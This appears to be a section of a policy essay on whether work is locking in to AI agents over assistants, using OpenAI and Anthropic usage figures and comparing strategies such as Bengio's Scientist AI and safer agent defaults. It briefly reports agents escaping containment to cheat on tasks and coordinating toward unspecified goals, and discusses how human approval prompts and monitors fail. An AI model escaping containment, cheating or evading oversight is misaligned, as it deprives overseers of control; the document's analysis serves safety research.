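The signs below follow from the theories of increasing returns, switching costs and dominant designs. A field can close in favour of either paradigm.

| Sign | Open | Closing | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | Both paradigms keep many users | One gains in every kind of work | One has nearly everyone, including people who would prefer the other |
| Rival designs | New ones appear and find users | Most new products copy the leader | Rivals survive only in specialities |
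| Spending on complements | Connectors and staff training serve both | Most new spending serves one | Firms have reorganised jobs so that the other no longer fits |
| Training of models | Companies train for both | One takes priority | Models become worse at the other |
| Switching | People move in both directions | Most move in one direction | Hardly anyone moves back, even after bad results |
| Standards | Shared rules suit both | New features serve one first | Products can't connect without the leader's rules |
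| Laws and contracts | They apply whoever chooses the steps | Some assume one form | Most require or assume one form |

These signs probably won't change at the same time. Developers build connectors and train models for the use they expect, so their spending should shift before most users do. Laws usually change after that. A contract relies on delegation to AI, for example, if its deadline is too short for people to carry out the steps themselves.

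Switching is the sign that deserves the most weight, because in Arthur's model lock-in begins when people who naturally prefer the trailing technology choose the leader anyway. A large market share doesn't show this by itself, since the leader's users may all like it best.

### What OpenAI found among Codex users

The most detailed figures on shares of use come from OpenAI, which sells both paradigms. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of Codex, an agent that OpenAI released for programmers in April 2025 and later opened to other office workers. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. They used automated classifiers to sort requests so that no researcher had to read users' messages.

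The study compares individuals on personal plans, members of organisations on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff. The staff have unlimited use of AI, training and expert colleagues, so the study treats them as an example of what happens when few obstacles remain. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, but use differed widely among the three groups in June.

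| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of the text that both products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows give very different impressions because agents generate far more text, which the study measures in tokens. If 1% of individuals account for 16.5% of the tokens through Codex, they generate on average about 20 times as many tokens there as the average user does in ChatGPT. Token shares are therefore a better measure of how much work the machines do than of how many people have changed their habits.

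Heavy users also distort the totals within professions. In the organisations studied, Codex generated 88.3% of engineers' tokens overall, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. The average better reflects what most people do, and it suggests that most legal staff had hardly started to delegate.

New ways of working with AI might start quickly. ChatGPT remained the default work tool inside OpenAI for several months after Codex's release, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). About 40% of employees used Codex in August 2025 and nearly 98% did by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. In functions such as legal work and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April and about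 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and Codex was improving.

People also asked for bigger pieces of work. A classifier estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request in a 0.1% sample of individual accounts. The share of these Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These figures measure what people requested, and the agent may not have done the work well. In Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), a researcher named Hall describes having an AI tool update an old paper. The tool gathered data and drafted a new paper with little prompting, but a graduate student who checked the work found missing data and coding errors.

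### Three agent users for every hundred ChatGPT users

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Its agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million, or about 3% as many.

That small share doesn't guarantee plenty of time. If the number of agent users grew fivefold every six months, 35 million would become 875 million in a year, nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's present total. Such growth rarely lasts, since the keenest users tend to join first. But agent use has begun to spread beyond programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported in June that office workers who aren't developers made up about 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users and were increasing more than three times as fast as developers.

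OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people on personal plans used ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. So far, consumers seem to be using agents alongside chat rather than instead of it.

### Anthropic's measures of augmentation and automation

Anthropic has published a different measure since February 2025. It sorts conversations with Claude into "augmentation", where people learn something, refine work with Claude or ask for feedback, and "automation", where they hand over a task and add little except corrections. Anthropic reports separate figures for Claude.ai, its consumer product, and its API, which other software uses to send requests to Claude. The table combines figures from Anthropic (2026) and Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*.

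| Date of data | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Automation, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not yet covered |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |

PPC Land reported that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly to 53% by February 2026. Anthropic also reported a sharp fall in automation on the API that month.

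Anthropic uses its own models to classify the conversations, and its switch to a newer one may have produced automation's brief lead in August. When Appel and colleagues repeated the classification with the older model, automation fell from 49% to 45%. If about 4% of conversations still fitted neither category, augmentation would have kept a narrow lead. Anthropic changed the model again before the November figures, which could account for much of the apparent shift back to augmentation. The longer-term rise in whole-task requests, between January and August, is more convincing because it appeared with both models and in many occupations.

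The programmatic figures are even harder to interpret. Each API record contains one request and one response, even if it comes from the middle of a longer session. Claude Code splits a programming job into many calls, so an afternoon of delegated work can look like dozens of small exchanges. PPC Land attributes February's fall in automation to the way workflows are classified. The fall is poor evidence that people were doing delegated steps themselves again.

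Programming's move from chat to Claude Code also distorts the comparison. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% on the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. This shift could make the remaining Claude.ai conversations look more collaborative even if nobody's preferences had changed.

Automation in this sense also differs from using an agent. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. This counts as automation because the user hands over the whole task, but it involves few decisions, and an assistant could do it in a single reply.

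Anthropic's mid-2026 report puts more weight on a 1-to-5 scale of autonomy, which comes closer to measuring who chooses the steps. Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

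A gap of 0.26 points remained when both products used Anthropic's Sonnet models. This supports the first premise, that more than one paradigm is workable, and suggests that a product's design influences how much people delegate. But people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason.

### Saved workflows, new jobs and scarce attention

Complements have shifted more towards agents than consumer use has. The share of Codex users who used a "skill", a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. A firm that has written its reporting rules into such files can delegate the next report more easily. The files themselves make it only a little harder to switch back from agents to people, since people could follow the same instructions.

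Changes to jobs are harder to undo. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they probably went further than most.

Anthropic has gone further. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Junior technical staff made up a smaller share of its hires, and its managers put more weight on judgement and less on implementation skill. If many firms do the same, it will become harder to return to assistants.

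Johnston and colleagues compare this reorganisation with the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left the factory floor as it was. The larger gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Firms can rearrange software and office work at much lower cost, so the equivalent change may take years instead of decades. The low cost of experimenting could also help alternatives to agents, but mainly before firms have lost the skills those alternatives need.

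Human attention may slow the change. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that agents waiting for a person cause 80% of the delays in the company's Claude sessions. The shortage of attention creates demand for tools that help people understand and judge a large body of work, and so an opportunity for designs that support thinking. It also gives companies a reason to remove people from the process.

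The evidence on models, standards and laws is less direct. OpenAI's promotion of GPT-5.2 for long-running agents suggests that delegation has become a priority in training. Researchers could test whether this is making models worse as assistants by giving successive models the same tasks while a person chooses each step. Falling scores would be a warning that the core of the technology was becoming locked in to agents. Among the standards, MCP supports both assistants and agents, while A2A mainly supports agents. A2A leaves companies to decide how long a person's approval lasts, so a legal assumption in favour of agents may first appear in their contracts.

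### Why growth can't settle the question

Agents would spread quickly if they were simply better, or if each adopter made them more attractive to the next. Johnston and colleagues argue that capability can't be the whole explanation, because people with access to the same model use it very differently. They say that access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results also matter. That is some evidence for reinforcement, since early adopters can supply several of these to their colleagues. But OpenAI's staff also have unlimited use of the product and do work that suits it, which would encourage them to delegate even if nobody else did.

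A large firm could test whether an agent spreads because of its merits or because others have already adopted it. The firm would give the same agent to 100 teams and let them choose how to work. Fifty teams, picked at random, would also receive saved workflows and advice from earlier users. If 60% of the teams in each group came to rely on the agent, its merits would probably be enough to explain its spread. If 60% did so with the extra help but only 20% without it, past adoption would explain much of the spread.

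The categories are also imprecise. Vendors decide which products count as agents, and Anthropic groups Cowork with chat in much of its latest report. In one week of June, 21.9% of exchanges in ChatGPT used an outside tool, while 39.7% of those in Codex used none. A single session can also combine the two paradigms. The first request in a Codex session is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which suggests that people delegate a large piece and then direct smaller changes. Argument maps and ambient editors have no separate category, so a promising rival could grow for some time without showing up in the data.

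### Consumers, software, other office work and infrastructure

For consumers, the choice is still open, though assistants are well ahead of agents. Hardly any individuals used Codex in June, chat use was growing, and most personal tasks don't require a firm to reorganise anything. The window would count as closing if, by the end of 2027, a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users delegated a task of several steps in a typical week and their use of ordinary chat was falling. The measure should count delegated tasks rather than the use of particular products, because companies can put agents behind the same chat box. If fewer than 5% of users were delegating such tasks after another year of heavy promotion, the assistant's lead would look more durable than the industry expects.

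In software work, the window is closing in favour of agents. The average engineer's Codex share in the organisations studied had grown fivefold since January, and programmers have tests that make delegated work easier to check. Inside OpenAI the choice between chat and agents looks settled, although staff could easily return to chat. The average engineer elsewhere was still far from that point, at 26.8%. The window would count as closed if this share passed 75% within a year and surveys found that programmers who prefer to choose the steps were using agents anyway. If the share levelled off below 50% in firms where everyone had access, a lasting division of tasks between chat and agents would be more likely.

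Other office work is open but could close quickly, as the change among OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters shows. People's wishes are compatible with both paradigms. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, over half hoped for meaningful work in collaboration with AI, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. The most informative sign would be a similar jump within the next year at several unrelated firms outside the AI industry. This field would be closing if those firms also stopped hiring juniors to do the underlying work, but it would remain open if they bought agents and their staff kept choosing the steps in work that agents did well.

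In infrastructure, the question of how models connect to tools is nearly settled, and the outcome favours neither paradigm. The rules for identity, discovery and approval are still open, and they matter more to the choice between the paradigms. They would be moving towards full delegation if, within a year, MCP dropped its recommendation that a person be able to refuse tool calls, or if major services began to offer some functions only to agents. If Anthropic and OpenAI instead both used a shared standard for specific, short-lived approvals, it would remain practical for people to let an agent choose the steps but decide for themselves which ones it may take.

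## Replacing the agent paradigm or making it safer from within

Even in software work, where agents are becoming the dominant approach, companies haven't settled how agents should ask for approval or identify themselves. Someone who wants people to keep control can therefore either try to replace the agent paradigm or accept it and change how agents behave by default.

### Scientist AI

The most developed plan for an alternative comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped create modern neural networks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. He blames this behaviour on training, in which models first learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and then earn rewards for answers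 that people approve of.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

Scientist AI's training would differ from a language model's in two ways. First, it would treat claims in text as things people said and try to explain why they said them. If thousands of web pages claim that the Earth is flat, a language model learns to continue such pages. Scientist AI would look for the best explanation of the claim, which is that the people making it are mistaken. Second, training would never reward a prediction for its effects. An election forecast can sway voters, so a system rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true might learn to make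 self-fulfilling ones. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, which its forecasts can't change.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause harm despite a safety check, the predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and training doesn't directly favour them. As a rough illustration, if harm required ten false answers and each had an independent 10% chance, it would happen about once in 10 billion attempts. Errors with a common cause would be far more frequent. For example, if the data contained nothing about a hazard, the predictor might miss it every time. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes like this or deliberate misuse. The paper sets requirements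 for labelling the text but doesn't provide a finished method.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany have committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. That is far more than most research groups have, but a model to rival the leading ones would cost billions, according to Wiblin's *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). Critics also think LawZero's work may arrive too late to matter. LawZero could move faster by adapting existing open models, but would then lose the mathematical guarantees.

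The plan has also moved closer to agents. Scientist AI will first be used to check the actions of systems such as Claude and block any that seem too risky. Bengio told Wiblin that the next step is an agent, built from the predictor, that would work by estimating how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely. The agent would still choose the steps, so Scientist AI is more of a challenge to how companies train models than to delegation.

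### Limits on autonomy and the case for tool AI

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object only to the most autonomous systems. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model chooses between set paths, selects tools and decides whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people cede control, and they find no clear benefit from full autonomy. They cite, for example, a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

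Coding agents now routinely write and run code. The paper's definition of full autonomy covers systems that run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", so whether coding agents meet it depends on their limits. An agent that can change only a test copy of a website would not meet it. In practice, the paper's position supports restricting agents rather than replacing them.

"Tool AI" goes further. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in the early 2010s, using Google Maps as the model. The software compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to trick its user, because it isn't trying to maximise anything. Today's chat assistants only partly fit this description, because they leave the user to act but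 companies train them to win approval, which is part of what Bengio objects to.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools both as products and as learners.

Agents have an advantage as products because they don't wait for people. Suppose an AI system needs 50 minutes for a task and a person needs 10 to check it. The check lengthens the work from 50 minutes to 60. If a later system needs only 5 minutes, the same check lengthens the work from 5 minutes to 15, making it take three times as long. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern reports that in "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, human mistakes increasingly decided the games from about 2007.

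Agents can direct their own learning by choosing what to study and testing their own ideas. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting moves from human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it never has to perform worse than a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the best plan may be one that the tool carries out itself.

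The industry's move from chatbots to agents fits Gwern's forecast. Still, the argument about learning doesn't rule out human control. AlphaGo practised inside a game, and a company can likewise let a model experiment in simulations but require a person's approval for actions elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also argue in their 2025 paper that a predictor could help design informative experiments without being an agent.

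The commercial argument depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a $2,000 error in 2% of its tasks, and a person can check each task for $10. The average loss is $40 a task, so checking is worthwhile if the person catches more than a quarter of the errors. But if the firm pays only $200 of each error and its customers bear the rest, even perfect checking saves the firm only $4 a task, less than the check costs, so the firm will stop checking. A liability rule that made the firm pay the full cost of errors would restore its reason to check. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

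Some people also want to take the steps themselves. A student wants to learn how to solve the problem, a patient may want to choose the treatment, and people still play chess without help although computers play better. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues more broadly that people should use AI only as a tool for their own purposes, because machines can't currently act with forethought or reflect on what they do. But drivers, as Gwern points out, want to reach their destination, not to receive excellent directions. In most paid work, the customer is also buying a result and has little reason to pay more so that somebody else can choose the steps.

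### Five safer defaults

Someone who expects agents to prevail can still influence how those agents behave by default. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, where a shop's website charged sales tax twice, now has to refund the customers.

With safer defaults, the agent would ask the owner to approve the whole batch of refunds and its total cost, but wouldn't ask about every file it opened. Its permission would cover only refunds of overpaid tax and would expire that evening. It would keep a readable record of whom it paid and why. The payments company would hold the refunds for a day so the owner could cancel them. The agent would also identify itself as acting for the shop, so the payments company could block it without blocking the owner.

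The shop's AI supplier could provide the first three features by itself. Cancellation and identification need the payments company's cooperation, which makes them harder to introduce but also harder to remove.

### How encryption became the web's default

Encrypted web traffic is a good precedent for a default that became locked in. Websites could encrypt their traffic with the HTTPS protocol from the mid-1990s, but most didn't, partly because the necessary certificates cost money and were awkward to install. In late 2015 the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser started labelling all unencrypted pages "not secure". The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40% in late 2015 to about 80% in early 2020.

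By then a website had good reasons not to go back to unencrypted pages. Browsers let only encrypted pages use certain features, such as finding a visitor's location, and would have warned visitors to an unencrypted site. Hosting companies had also included certificates in their standard service. Encryption was locked in because so much other software was designed around it.

Let's Encrypt cost about $3 million a year in its early years, which a foundation could afford. But it had help from much larger companies, including the browser makers that controlled the warnings. A free service that issued credentials to agents might spread identification in a similar way, but only if major websites or payments companies asked for them. The credentials would also share a weakness of web certificates, which prove who controls a site's address but not whether that person is honest.

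### Why people approve without reading

The permission prompts in Claude Code had no comparable protection. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called asking before every file change and command "a safe default", but noted that it kept people from leaving a large task to run. By August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several plans. No other company's software relied on the prompts, so Anthropic could drop them by changing a setting.

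Other safeguards will face the same pressure if they slow agents down or take work to maintain. A sandbox, for instance, is safe but must be reconfigured for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The prompts were also a poor safeguard. The technology site Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's tests, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the model that reviews actions in auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the liability example, a person who caught 13.6% of errors would save $5.44 a task but cost $10.

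Anthropic was testing its own product, and testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk. But real users also approve nearly all prompts. The news site The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. Anthropic's change may well have made users safer while giving them less say, which would satisfy people who mainly fear accidents but not those who want humans to choose the agent's steps.

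People seem to pay attention when the question is worth their time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to step-by-step review when the work affects other teams. A sensible default would therefore ask for approval rarely, for the overall plan and for actions that affect other people or can't be undone.

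Another objection is that safer agents may spread faster and so cause more accidents overall. If people delegate 1,000 tasks and 1% cause accidents, there are 10 accidents. If better defaults halve the accident rate but encourage people to delegate 3,000 tasks, there are 15. The objection is stronger for consumers, most of whom don't yet use agents, than for programmers, who are adopting them quickly anyway. It leaves out the benefits of the extra 2,000 tasks.

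### The two strategies compared

Each premise of the argument for early steering demands something different from the two strategies.

| Premise | Replacing agents | Improving agents |
|---|---|---|
| More than one option is workable | People must keep choosing the alternative over agents | Agents must remain useful with the safeguards |
| Adoption reinforces the leader | This hinders the campaign wherever agents lead | This helps once other software expects the safeguards |
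| Reinforcement isn't yet decisive | The choice of paradigm must be open | Only the choice of defaults must be open |
| A small push is enough | Unlikely without a competitive product | More likely through a shared service than a company's settings |
| We can tell which outcome is better | Requires comparing whole ways of working | Requires judging particular safeguards |
| The result lasts | Depends on skills, laws and future models | Depends on whether others rely on the safeguards |

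Improving agents is easier than replacing them in almost every respect, but replacing them could bring a larger gain, since better defaults do little to stop people losing skills. To compare the two, suppose a foundation can fund only one of two equally expensive campaigns, with these illustrative figures. Replacing agents in some field has a 2% chance of success and would be worth $500 million a year to society for five years. Improving their defaults has a 20% chance and would be worth $100 million a year for four years. The expected value of each campaign is its chance of success multiplied by the yearly gain and the number of years.

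| Assumption | Replacing agents | Improving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $50m | **$80m** |
| The chance of replacing agents is only 0.5% | $12.5m | **$80m** |
| The alternative lasts ten years | **$100m** | $80m |
| Companies drop the safer defaults after one year | **$50m** | $20m |
| There is a 30% chance that the alternative does as much harm as it was meant to do good | $20m | **$80m** |

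With the other starting figures unchanged, replacing agents is better if its chance of success is above 3.2% or its result lasts more than eight years. It is also better if faster adoption of agents reduces the yearly gain from safer defaults to less than $62.5 million.

The answer can therefore differ between fields. In software, where agents already lead, even a 2% chance of replacing them may be optimistic. The case for an alternative is stronger in schools, because pupils need to practise the steps themselves and schools can decide which tools they use.

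### Mixed strategies

A foundation could also improve agents now while maintaining research on an alternative, as a few university groups did with neural networks, in case replacing agents becomes more feasible. Suppose this upkeep costs a tenth as much as a campaign to replace agents, and there is a 10% chance that an accident or a new kind of model will raise the campaign's chance of success from 2% to 20%. A campaign at that point would be worth $500 million. If nobody could run it without a ready alternative, being prepared is worth $50 million today, the same as campaigning now. The expected cost is a fifth as much, counting the upkeep and a 10% chance of paying for a campaign.

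LawZero is already pursuing something like a mixed strategy. It is developing its predictor to help scientists form hypotheses, and using the predictor to check other companies' agents would bring it users and practical tests. But the work on agents could crowd out the work for scientists, much as the success of chat absorbed OpenAI's attention. A reliable check would also make agents more attractive to cautious buyers.

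Some defaults would serve both strategies. If an agent's record listed the remaining steps as well as the completed ones, a person could take over halfway and finish the work. Staff who did this regularly would stay in practice, and their firm could return to assistants at a lower cost. AI companies have little reason to make it easy to stop delegating, so an outside group could usefully design a common format for these handovers and persuade large buyers to require it.
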